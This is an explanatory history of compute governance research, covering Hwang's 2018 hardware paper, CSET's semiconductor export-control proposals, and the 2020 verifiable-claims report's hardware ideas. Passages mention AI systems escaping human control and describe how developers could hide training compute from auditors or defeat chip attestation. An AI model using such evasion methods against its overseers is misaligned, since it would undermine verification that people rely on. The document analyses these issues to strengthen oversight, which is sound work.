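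- In self-play, a program produces its own experience by competing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level in Go, chess and shogi without studying any human games. The method suits problems that resemble a contest.
- In meta-learning, a computer searches for a good network design, a job that researchers had done by hand. A better design may need less data, but the developer has to pay for compute to find it and then for more compute to train it.

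The cost of data varies greatly from one industry to another, and privacy or copyright law can make it impossible to obtain. Companies can rent compute, so Hwang thought automation would come sooner in fields where compute could replace data, such as robotics, financial trading, online advertising and military drones.

Hwang expected the same methods to concentrate the market. A farm-machinery company might own decades of records that no competitor could obtain, but a technology company with enough compute could simulate the machines instead. Google and Facebook, with their large supply of compute, could then enter industries where they had no data, and other businesses would rent AI from them. He thought meta-learning was more likely to strengthen companies that already had both AI experts and compute, although in theory it might help companies that had no experts.

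The forecast about data was only partly right. The language models that came to dominate AI needed both more compute and more data. The training of reasoning models is closer to self-play. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. Developers thus use compute where they would otherwise need examples written by people.

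The market did become concentrated, and many businesses now rent their AI from a handful of developers. But Hwang did not foresee who these would be. They include Google, but also OpenAI, which was a small laboratory in 2018, and Anthropic and xAI, which did not yet exist. The last three raised enough money to buy or rent vast amounts of compute. This supports Hwang's view that access to compute would decide who could compete, but older companies' existing compute protected them less than he expected.

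### The claim, the tools and the warning

In his conclusion, Hwang called hardware "one tangible point of control" for people who want to shape the effects of AI. He wrote that hardware and its production are more centralised, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation than software and data.

The market shares support the first part of this claim well, but Hwang offered much less evidence that hardware is easy to monitor. A government may know that TSMC makes most advanced chips without knowing where each chip goes. If it does know where a chip is, it still cannot tell from the location what the owner is computing. Hwang did not propose a way to find out. Later researchers had to work on both problems, and neither has an easy solution.

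Hwang foresaw three kinds of policy. Export controls and other trade measures would matter because so few countries design and make the chips. Industrial policy could build up domestic production, as SEMATECH had tried to do, or guarantee that companies and public bodies had access to compute. Regulations and industry standards could favour particular hardware architectures for AI products. He gave no example of such a standard, but his discussion of photos suggests a rule that favours processing personal data on the user's own device. He did not propose limits on the size of training runs, a duty to report them, or chips that could help verify an agreement.

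Hwang presented these policies as an addition to the ethical principles that companies and professional bodies were drafting. He expected such principles to become harder to enforce as more people became able to use AI.

He also warned that governments might not always be able to use compute in this way. Researchers were working on one-shot learning, which trains a system on very few examples, and on transfer learning, which applies knowledge from one field to another. Success in either could reduce the need for compute. Restricting chips could also weaken this form of control, because people who feared losing access to them would have a reason to invest in such research. Hwang still thought that effective systems would probably continue to need a lot of compute, but he wanted policymakers to prepare for the possibility that they would not.

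Events have so far supported Hwang's main expectation. Algorithms have become much more efficient, but developers have used the savings to build better models, and the largest training runs have kept growing. It is harder to test whether restrictions encourage efficiency, because every developer gains from using less compute, including those who can buy all the chips they want. An efficient model from a restricted country is therefore weak evidence that the restrictions caused the improvement.

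### Compute in Allan Dafoe's research agenda

Five months after Hwang's paper, Allan Dafoe, the director of GovAI, published *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a long list of open questions for researchers. Dafoe was concerned with extreme risks from advanced AI, such as war between great powers or systems that escape human control, while Hwang had written mostly about surveillance, jobs, market power and geopolitics. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) described AI governance as "in its infancy", and Dafoe's agenda was meant to help newcomers find problems to work on.

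Dafoe asked about compute in several places, mostly as something to measure:

- How much compute, talent, data, insight and money do the leading organisations and countries have, and how quickly are these amounts changing?
- How far does performance improve with more compute, data or training time, and how quickly can a newcomer buy what it needs?
- How does the compute cost of training a system compare with the cost of running it? If running it is much cheaper, a developer could deploy thousands of copies as soon as training ends.
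- What are the advantages and drawbacks of closing off AI research, or assets such as compute, and when should the state become involved?

Dafoe cited Hwang in the first question and OpenAI's measurement of training compute in the discussion around the second. He also raised the possibility of a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has a large stock of chips when someone discovers a much better algorithm. AI could then improve suddenly, because nobody would have to wait for new hardware. Poorly secured computers would add to the danger, since an aggressive group could seize them.

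Dafoe treats compute as something to control only in the question about closing off assets, and he does not explain how a government might do it. The agenda does not cover the chip supply chain that Hwang had described. The omission is most noticeable in Dafoe's discussion of how countries might avoid an AI race. He thought countries were more likely to reach an agreement if each could check quickly and easily that the others were complying, but that this looked difficult for AI. He also considered an international agency modelled on the Atomic Development Authority, a body proposed in 1946 that would itself have controlled dangerous nuclear materials. He did not say what the agency would have to control for AI. Chips were an obvious candidate, but Dafoe cited Hwang only in a footnote about measuring inputs.

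## Semiconductor research at Georgetown's CSET, 2019–2021

The chip supply chain, which Dafoe's agenda had left out, became a main subject of research at CSET within months. Between 2019 and 2021, the centre's researchers worked out which parts of the chain the United States and its allies could deny to China, and in what order. They advised the allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, but to keep selling it most of the chips.

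### The comment of January 2019

In November 2018 BIS asked the public which "emerging technologies" it should place under export control. The notice listed 14 categories, of which AI had the longest entry, and drew 245 comments (Fischer, Leung et al., *AI Policy Levers*, 2021). Jason Matheny, CSET's director, sent one on 10 January 2019. He compared software, chips and chipmaking equipment as targets and recommended controlling only the equipment (Matheny, 2019).

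Matheny thought software was a poor target for export controls because people can copy or steal it easily and lawyers would struggle to define it. He also thought controls would hurt the United States. Companies would lose the export revenue that paid for their research, foreign researchers would go elsewhere, and the fragile relationship between the government and AI companies would get worse. He made an exception for narrow controls on products such as censorship and mass-surveillance tools.

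He called AI chips "not currently desirable" as a target because he expected import substitution. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, the builders used a Chinese design, the SW26010. Less than a year and a half later TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, and it kept the title for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Chinese chip industry gained similar sums and valuable experience. (Matheny dates the ban to 2016, but Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, gives 2015, which fits the rest of the story.)

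The case shows that a government determined to have a particular machine can replace an imported chip. It is weaker evidence that the ban led to the replacement, because advanced chips take so long to design and make that work on the SW26010 had probably begun before the ban. One supercomputer also needs far fewer chips than a country's whole AI industry.

Chipmaking equipment looked much more promising. Companies in the United States made 47% of it, Japanese companies 30% and Dutch companies over 17%, so three friendly countries had about 94% of the market. A latest-generation lithography machine cost $120 million, and all the equipment in one factory typically cost over $10 billion. Matheny argued that rivals could not easily copy the machines, which drew on decades of experience, or smuggle them, because they were large and fragile.

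He added that export controls on equipment already existed and had not led to import substitution. This was a poor test, because the controls were so loose that China could still buy the machines and had little reason to replace them with its own. Khan found that the US government had approved most licence applications, and that by 2018 the rules covered almost no American equipment exports. Companies filed only seven applications to send such equipment to China that year, and the government approved all of them.

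The history of smuggling is also less reassuring than Matheny suggested. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) cites a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union spent $2 billion between the early 1970s and 1986 on more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 factories. Today's machines are probably harder to divert, because the manufacturers' engineers usually help install them.

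### Equipment first, then chips

In February 2020 Carrick Flynn of CSET expanded the comment into a short paper, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, which distinguished general-purpose AI software from software for one application. Flynn (2020) compared general-purpose libraries such as Google's TensorFlow to a machinist's shop, where engineers make specialised tools. Companies gave these libraries away and wanted everyone to use them, so controlling their export would have been hopeless. Existing rules covered sensitive applications, and the companies that made those applications had a commercial interest in preventing copies.

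Flynn's main addition was to argue for restricting chipmaking equipment before chips. If the United States restricted chips while still exporting the equipment, China would use it to make its own chips. Restricting equipment first would keep China dependent on imported chips, which the allies could later refuse to sell to particular buyers.

Flynn reinterpreted the TaihuLight case to support this. It was unclear who made the computer's SW26010 processor, but one source named SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. Until 2016 SMIC belonged to an American programme that let it import chipmaking equipment without the normal licence review. Flynn therefore raised the possibility that the United States had sold China the equipment it needed to get around the American ban.

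A better example is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips. In 2018, when the company was installing equipment in a new $6 billion factory, BIS put it on the Entity List over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American company Micron. Engineers from ASML and American equipment suppliers left, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. This is strong evidence that a new factory cannot start without foreign suppliers, but it does not show how long an established factory could keep running without them.

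### What the controls would do to Chinese factories

In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, an April 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, Flynn and his colleague Saif Khan estimated the effect of equipment controls on China as a whole. Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a "node" and name it after a size in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Khan and Flynn counted 94 chipmakers with current or planned capacity at the 180 nm node, which dates from 1999, or at newer ones. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel had or planned capacity at 5 nm. SMIC had just begun to make small numbers of chips at 14 nm, about five years behind, even though state subsidies equalled more than 40% of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3% for the three leaders.

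Khan and Flynn wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to stop selling China lithography machines for nodes of 45 nm and below. These include EUV machines and the previous generation, called argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had recently declined to renew ASML's licence to send China an EUV machine. China could still buy ArF immersion machines, partly because of how the rules measured them. The rules covered machines that could print features of 45 nm or less, according to this formula:

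smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The best ArF immersion machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can gather) of 1.35, which gives 50 nm, just outside the rule. Yet chipmakers used these machines for nodes as advanced as 7 nm. Khan and Flynn asked governments to close the loophole.

CSET researchers estimated that Chinese companies had 15.2% of the world's chipmaking capacity, measured by the number of silicon wafers that factories could process. Measured by the number of transistors on those wafers, which gives more weight to advanced chips, the share was only 3%. With the proposed controls, China's share would fall to 10.6% by wafers and 0.2% by transistors.

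The fall to 0.2% is a long-run estimate, because Khan and Flynn assumed that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nm and below. The machines already in Chinese factories would first have to wear out, and Chinese engineers would have to fail to maintain them. Khan and Flynn thought this reasonable because even ordinary repairs were difficult and expensive, but they did not say how many years it would take.

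Khan and Flynn also argued that equipment makers would lose little in the long run. The world would need the same number of chips wherever they were made, so companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would buy the machines that China could not. This is plausible for ordinary demand but less convincing for the extra machines that China bought with subsidies. They conceded that losing those sales would hurt in the near term.

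### Khan's three goals and eight options

Khan's report of January 2021 is the fullest statement of CSET's strategy. He gave it two aims: to keep China dependent on imported advanced chips, and to keep production in the United States and allied democracies. Export controls would serve these aims through three goals, with eight numbered options:

| Goal | Option | What the allies would restrict |
|---|---|---|
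| Slow the building of chip factories | 1 | Chipmaking equipment: lithography machines, other critical machines, or both |
| | 2 | Patterned masks, light-sensitive coatings and the machines that make masks |
| | 3 | Design software adapted to Chinese factories |
| Slow the improvement of chip design | 4 | Design software and licensed circuit designs for Chinese chip designers |
| | 5 | Technical files from advanced factories that Chinese makers of design software need |
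| Control access to chips | 6 | Chips, including those that foreign factories make with allied equipment, software or designs |
| | 7 | Circuit designs that Chinese factories could turn into chips |
| | 8 | Large purchases of cloud computing |

Khan recommended that governments first control the equipment and materials that chip factories need, and turn to chip design only if those controls failed or proved politically impossible. He treated design controls as a backup because Chinese companies could pirate design software and American suppliers would lose customers. Controls on the chips themselves would come last, once China had no good domestic substitute.

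Khan saw advantages in both a narrow and a broad version of the first option. Controls on lithography alone would be simple and need only Dutch and Japanese cooperation. But China could then spend billions of dollars a year on that one technology. The Chinese company SMEE was already developing an ArF immersion machine, although Khan expected it to process wafers less than a third as fast as the leading machines. If the allies also restricted other critical machines, China would have to replace all of them at once. The United States would also give up sales of its own, which might help persuade the Dutch and Japanese to do the same.

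The cost would depend on which nodes the allies chose to cover. Khan compared four thresholds:

| Nodes covered | Cost of chips at the nodes left to China, compared with 5 nm | Projected Chinese equipment spending covered, 2021 | Equipment makers' lost gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
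| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $920 million |
| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | None | Minimal |

The second column includes the cost of running the chips, since older ones use more energy. To estimate the losses, Khan assumed that the three main supplier countries had 94% of the Chinese market, that companies kept 45% of their revenue after production costs, and that sales took two years to recover. He suggested that governments give the companies research funding equal to their losses. He called 45 nm the boldest threshold but thought that 28 or 16 nm would remain effective for longer. China was already developing equipment for 28 nm but had no comprehensive effort for 16 nm.

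Khan insisted that the supplier countries act together, because otherwise China could buy from America's allies. The only effective way for the United States to act alone was a rule like the one it had applied in 2020 to foreign-made chips for Huawei. TSMC had complied with that rule. Khan wanted to reserve such rules for major security risks, because frequent use would give foreign companies a reason to stop buying American technology.

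### Cloud access and civilian chips

The eighth option addressed access to chips through cloud computing. A Chinese organisation could set up a shell company in the United States and rent computing power on chips it was not allowed to import. Export controls would not apply because no chip would cross a border. Khan proposed that cloud companies check the identity and plans of customers who made very large purchases, and that these customers need a licence whenever they would have needed one to import the chips. He left open which law could achieve this.

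For chips themselves, Khan recommended that the allies refuse sales to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies that worked with the military, but broadly permit sales for peaceful commercial use. American chipmakers depended on Chinese customers, who accounted for 24% of Nvidia's revenue. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese government gave its chip industry $15 billion a year. A broad ban could have redirected much of that private spending to Chinese chipmakers, the import substitution that CSET wanted to avoid. Khan also did not want to harm China's wider economy.

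At the time, the United States had hardly begun to control exports of AI chips. Khan's October 2020 survey found that the general controls on exports to China covered FPGAs but not GPUs. It was unclear whether they covered specialised AI chips. A Chinese company could buy advanced GPUs without a licence unless it was on a list of restricted buyers.

A weakness of CSET's policy is that an exporter can refuse to sell to the Chinese military but cannot easily stop a civilian buyer from passing chips on or doing military work with them. Khan relied on monitoring to deal with this but said little about how officials would check what buyers did with their chips. The October 2022 controls departed from CSET's sequence by restricting advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment at the same time.

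### The 2021 Commission and CNAS

Matheny was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and national defence. The Commission's final report, published in March 2021, recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It also called for the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and ArF immersion machines to China, which closely matched CSET's advice.

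The Commission was less certain about export controls on AI technology in general. Fischer and colleagues report that it called for more of them but acknowledged that weak controls would give competitors access to sensitive technology, while strong ones could stifle innovation and make American companies less competitive.

CNAS published similar proposals in September 2022, a month before the new chip controls. In *Rewire*, Miller (2022) recommended that the United States support research on chokepoint technologies, tighten export controls on them, and work with allies to restrict chipmaking equipment and its components. *Rewire* also recommended limiting American investment in China's chip industry and offering China a deal to reduce subsidies on both sides. Khan had suggested a related deal, in which the allies would relax some controls if China ended its subsidies.

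Miller treated these controls as one part of a wider industrial policy that included training workers, funding prototypes and spreading chip factories across more countries. CSET's researchers had also called for public investment alongside controls. In 2022 CSET again warned against unilateral American controls on chipmaking equipment, this time with evidence about where American companies made their machines. Applied Materials did half of its manufacturing in Singapore, so ordinary American controls might not stop shipments from there to China.

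### Where the two lineages met

Researchers at CSET and GovAI knew one another well. Remco Zwetsloot was both a research fellow at CSET and an affiliate of GovAI, according to Brookings' April 2020 podcast transcript, *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions*. In a 2020 paper, Flynn thanked Jade Leung, GovAI's head of research, and Amanda Askell of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy funded both centres.

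Leung, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Allan Dafoe had written about export controls a few months before Flynn. *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019) called them a poor tool for emerging technologies unless governments used them carefully. During the Cold War the US government had funded much of the technology it wanted to protect, but AI came from multinational companies that depended on foreign customers and staff. Controls work best when a few cooperating countries dominate the supply of something tangible, and most components of AI do not meet those conditions. The paper made an exception for the equipment and expertise behind AI chips, as Matheny had done.

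Their main historical example is a 1999 law that placed communications satellites under strict controls. They wrote that the law contributed to a fall in the American share of the satellite component market from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999, but it came at the end of that period and so can explain little of the fall.

The two groups agreed about equipment but had different goals. CSET's researchers wanted democracies to keep their lead in AI and to have leverage over China's military, domestic surveillance and wider conduct. Leung and colleagues feared that pursuing a lead could itself become dangerous by dividing the world into rival blocs and hindering cooperation on global problems. They wanted the United States to invest in education, admit more foreign researchers and remain open to working with China on AI safety and technical standards.

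The two programmes overlapped in places. Flynn expected Chinese dependence to promote global stability and human rights, and Leung and colleagues supported American technological leadership if the government pursued it with caution. Khan came closest to combining the programmes, in a one-page "AI governance proposal" within his 2021 report. The allies would first require sellers to report the buyers, types and quantities of advanced data-centre AI chips sold in countries of concern. They could then cut off anyone who developed AI for military purposes, or so unsafely that competitors might lower their own standards to keep up. One of his examples was a foreign government using AI on a large scale to find software vulnerabilities for attacks on the United States.

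Khan shared AI safety researchers' concern about a race to the bottom and proposed using chip sales as a source of information. But the reports would cover only countries of concern, so an American company that trained a dangerous model on American chips would not have to report anything.

Two months later Khan co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* with Fischer, Leung, Dafoe and four others. GovAI published the report, which was meant mainly for AI governance researchers and contained no policy recommendations. It described ten powers that the US government already had over AI and ranked them by how likely the government was to use them for national security. Research funding came first, followed by limits on foreign investment and then export controls. All three were already in use and likely to expand.

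They ranked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies for national defence, much lower. They thought the government was unlikely to use it on AI unless security concerns rose substantially, and found it difficult to imagine why or how it would do so. In October 2023 President Biden invoked the law to make companies report their largest training runs.

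## The 2020 report on verifiable claims and its three hardware proposals

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examined how AI developers could support claims about their systems with evidence that outsiders could check. It was published in April 2020, the same month as Khan and Flynn's study of equipment controls, and both of them contributed to it. Most of the lead authors worked at OpenAI or the University of Cambridge. The full list of 59 names includes Dafoe, Leung and Sastry as well as two researchers from CNAS, so both groups that studied compute took part, although being listed did not imply agreement with the whole report.

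### Promises that outsiders could not check

By 2020, many AI companies had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and people outside a company could seldom tell whether it followed them. Critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues drew a comparison with aviation, where passengers can rely on the laws, technologies and institutions that keep flying safe, so they do not have to trust a manufacturer's publicity.

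The report defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. A customer might want to verify that a translation service keeps sensitive documents private, and a regulator might want to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. Developers also need to check one another's claims, because a company that cannot tell whether its competitors follow good safety practices may cut corners to keep up.

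The report grew out of a workshop that some of its authors held in April 2019. Four of its ten recommendations concern institutions and call for independent audits, "red team" exercises in which people look for ways to misuse a system, rewards for finding bias and safety flaws, and sharing of information about accidents. Three concern software and call for records of how developers build and use a system, research into how models work internally, and training methods that protect private data. The other three concern hardware, which Brundage and colleagues wanted to use to provide evidence and to give more people the means to examine AI systems.

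### Security features for AI chips

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot interfere with a program running there or read its data. An iPhone, for instance, keeps the facial data for unlocking its screen in a physically separate enclave.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what software such a device is running. The device holds a secret key that its user cannot extract. When software loads, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. The person checking confirms that the signature comes from a genuine device, then compares the fingerprint with that of the software the owner promised to run.

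Researchers had already trained models inside enclaves by 2020, with some loss of performance. In one test with a small image classifier, each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes in an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.8%. But these demonstrations used general-purpose processors and GPUs, while the most demanding models increasingly ran on more specialised chips such as TPUs. The makers of those chips would have to pay for new security features with every design, which is expensive for a company that sells few chips of each kind.

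Brundage and colleagues recommended that industry and academia work together to develop security features for AI chips, or at least agree on how to use existing enclaves for machine learning. They thought one especially promising feature would be a guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip.

Nvidia has since added a "Confidential Computing" mode to its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and to the newer Blackwell chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, calls it the most mature platform of its type for AI. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works together with an Intel processor:

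1. The Intel processor places the customer's virtual machine (a software version of a complete computer) in encrypted memory. The data centre's own software never has the keys.
2. The GPU starts in a confidential state and exchanges only encrypted data with the processor. If there are several GPUs, the links between them are also encrypted.
3. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, which the customer can check from a distance.
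4. The GPU releases the keys for the session only after these reports pass the check.

A customer can attach several GPUs to one protected virtual machine, an arrangement that *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes as suitable for large-scale training. The most widely used AI chips thus offer much of what the 2020 report recommended. The report may have contributed little to this, since businesses that rent computers want their data kept private for their own reasons.

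The features are less useful for checking on the owner of the chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that trusted execution environments are designed to resist software attacks, and that someone with physical access may be able to defeat them. A cloud customer can often accept this risk, because a cloud company has little reason to tamper with its own servers. A government that wants to verify what a rival is doing has a harder problem, because the rival controls the building and everything in it. The owner can also leave the confidential mode off. Even when it is on, attestation identifies the software that the machine loaded at launch, but not how many operations the chip later performed or whether the owner has other chips elsewhere.

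### Counting compute precisely

Developers in 2020 often stated in their papers how much compute they had used, but there was no standard way to measure it. Even a developer who wanted to be open could not give a figure that outsiders could compare with another company's. Brundage and colleagues named three complications:

- **Numerical precision.** A chip can store a number in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and developers often mix these formats within one training run. An 8-bit operation needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one, yet each counts as one FLOP. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second, so a developer can double the count by changing the format without using more chips.
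- **Mixed hardware.** A project may run on several types of chip, each with its own peak speed and its own typical utilisation. A single formula with one set of assumptions will not fit them all.
- **Reused models.** Many projects begin with a model that somebody else has already trained. If the developer counts only the additional training, a very capable model may appear to have needed hardly any compute. If every project counts the original training as well, the same operations appear many times.

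Better accounting would help researchers compare results. It could also help an auditor discover unreported work by comparing the computing power a company has with the amount it says it used. For example, a company might own 10,000 H100s and report a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the auditor would ask how the company used the other two-thirds of that capacity.

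A developer could claim that chips used for training were serving customers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that reports using 80% of a data centre's compute for inference and 20% for training, while the whole site is working on one training run. The run would then be five times as large as the developer admits. A developer could also divide a large run into stages and present them as unrelated projects. An auditor can therefore compare capacity with reported use to decide what to ask about, but cannot confirm from that comparison that the answers are true.

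One proposed solution is to have the hardware count the computation. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a secure processor attached to each AI chip would issue a "receipt" with every intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the random numbers with which training began and add them up. Developers might try to hide earlier computation by bringing in its results as ordinary data, so a log would also record the amount and a fingerprint of everything that enters the cluster. The log would be small, about 30 megabytes for a million separate sources. The hard part is to build such processors into AI chips and protect them from owners who want to cheat. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 design for verifying training runs addresses the same problem by checking the run as a whole.

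Brundage and colleagues asked only that one or more AI laboratories account for a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same. They explicitly did not advocate requiring comprehensive reporting from everyone, because accounting costs money, it was unclear what would count as success, and a method that suited a simple project might fail on a complicated one. They also left open who should see the results, since companies have trade secrets and government laboratories have security concerns. Independent auditors might be able to examine figures that a developer would not publish. They saw reason for optimism in the growing share of computing done in very large data centres, which meant that a few operators could introduce good practices for much of the industry.

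Lawmakers were less cautious than Brundage and colleagues. From 2023, American and European rules attached duties to training compute, and regulators then had to specify how to count it. The European Commission's formulas are used to decide whether a law applies to a model, a narrower purpose than that of the full project accounts Brundage and colleagues had in mind. Their proposal depended on voluntary disclosure, which has declined at the leading laboratories.

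Research papers still count compute in inconsistent ways. *SLDBench v2* (2026), which draws on data from many earlier experiments, sorts their compute figures into four grades: operations reported by the source, operations derived from documented assumptions, substitutes that do not measure operations, and missing figures. One dataset has a column labelled as compute in FLOP that contains parameter counts. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a software tool that left out part of the "attention" calculation, in which a model relates the items in its input to one another, so the researchers had to recompute the totals for the affected runs. The policy paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists unclear measurement methods as a weakness of compute thresholds, but gives their usual measure as operations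 per second instead of total operations.

### Public computing power for researchers

Academics may need a large computer to test a company's claims. In 2020 many researchers were leaving universities for companies, partly because companies had more compute. Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments substantially increase funding for academic computing so that people with no financial interest in a product could examine it, a narrower reason than the usual one of supporting science. With more compute, academics could build open alternatives to commercial models, test large models on their own machines, use AI to search other AI systems for faults, and repeat training runs to check the costs that developers had reported.

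Companies already gave computing time to universities, but the report argued that governments would be more reliable providers, because a company's donations depend on how well its business is doing. It acknowledged that public money spent on chips could not be spent on other things, and that testing a model may take far less compute than training it.

The United States began planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2020. A task force produced a plan in January 2023, with an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *NAIRR FAQ*. The National Science Foundation started a pilot a year later. CSET estimated that the pilot's initial computers together equalled about 5,000 H100s. The problems described above affected this estimate, because the computing centres stated their speeds at different precisions and CSET had to convert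 them all to 16-bit operations. The estimate also depends on which version of the H100 is used for comparison. CSET's total of 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s equals 5,000 chips at about 750 trillion FLOP/s each, but only about 3,800 of the fastest version, which runs at 989 trillion.

Summit, a supercomputer due to close in October 2024, supplied 87.5% of that capacity. The pilot had allotted AI projects about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than a sixth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 used, and many projects had to share it.

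Newer machines have since joined. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100s or closely related chips. About 900 older A100s add the equivalent of fewer than 300 H100s. Some of these systems also serve researchers outside the pilot. Companies contribute too, and NSF announced a gift of one million H100-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park, equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year. But in January 2026, contributions from the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause, which supports the 2020 warning about relying on companies.

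The largest commercial sites have grown over the same period. Epoch AI put the biggest AI data centre of September 2024 at 100,000 H100 equivalents, about 20 times CSET's figure for the whole pilot. The biggest in November 2026 had 1.5 million H100 equivalents, around 1,100 times the pilot's number of H100-class chips. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has the largest power capacity, about 1,037 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

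The pilot is now becoming a permanent programme. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it has served about 900 research teams and educators, and that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money can be used to run and coordinate NAIRR but not to buy new computers, according to GrantExec's summary of the grant's terms, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a separate $100 million programme to support regional AI hubs, initially ten. Together, the two sums are about 5% of the 2023 estimate, although NSF also funds supercomputers from other budgets.

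Britain has spent more on dedicated machines. The first stage of its AI Research Resource cost £250 million and produced two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that 43 universities have run 414 projects on them, and that evaluators commissioned by the government judged the programme a success. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. These rankings overstate the machines' standing, because most AI companies do not enter their clusters. The government has promised more than £1 billion to expand the programme twentyfold by 2030.

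It is hard to say how much of the need this will meet. Salmon also cites a study for the government that estimates current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, of which national programmes meet around 15%. Meeting the lower estimate would take 3.8 million H100s running all year, and the national share would take more than 560,000. The £250 million behind Dawn and Isambard-AI could have bought only a small fraction of those, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else.

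California's scheme, CalCompute, is still a proposal. A 2025 state law on AI safety called for a plan for a public computing resource, but the state left it out of the budget in May 2026. An independent group then set up the planning consortium itself, with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. In November the agency recommended a publicly owned system on which independent researchers could test advanced models and evaluate safety measures. A surcharge on the fees developers pay to independent verifiers would fund the system.

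This Californian recommendation is the closest of the three schemes to the original purpose. NAIRR lists tests of existing models for "capabilities, security, and trust" among its possible uses, but most of its focus areas concern scientific discovery, data and training students. Public machines of NAIRR's present size are large enough for a good deal of testing but far too small to repeat the biggest training runs. Running at half their peak speed, all 1,360 H100-class chips could complete a run of GPT-4's estimated size in a year, but would need about 24 years for one of Grok 4's.

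Brundage and colleagues wrote when AI researchers still published most of their work, and they saw compute as a limiting factor for anyone who wanted to reproduce it. The leading companies now usually keep the weights of their commercial models secret, and without the weights a researcher cannot run a model on a public computer, however many chips it has.

### Why verifiable claims are not enough

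Brundage and colleagues did not think their proposals alone would make developers behave responsibly. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but the public cares more about the broad ones. For example, a developer can much more easily show that a model reached a certain score on a safety test than that the model is safe. Chip security has the same limitation, since attestation can confirm which program a machine loaded but not whether anyone should run it.

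Even a verifiable claim may go unchecked. Consumers who say they value privacy often choose a product for its convenience or brand, and Brundage and colleagues thought the burden of checking should not fall on consumers anyway. If someone does prove a claim false, the people harmed by the system may lack the political power to get anything changed. The authors concluded that regulation would be needed to make developers provide evidence for important claims and to limit uses of AI where safeguards for responsible development did not yet exist.

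## The October 2022 chip export controls and their later revisions

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued rules that made it very hard for anyone in China to buy the leading AI chips, or to get American equipment and support for making them. Several former CSET researchers had by then worked on technology policy in the White House, but the rules went well beyond what CSET had recommended for chips. BIS has revised them many times since, at first to close gaps and later, in part, to let sales resume.

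### From CSET to the White House

In January 2021, Tarun Chhabra, a former fellow at both CSET and Brookings, became senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy and defence staff. Saif Khan, who had written CSET's most complete plan for export controls, joined the same office. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, held senior technology posts in the White House from March 2021 until mid-2022, when he left to run the RAND Corporation, a few months before the rules came out.

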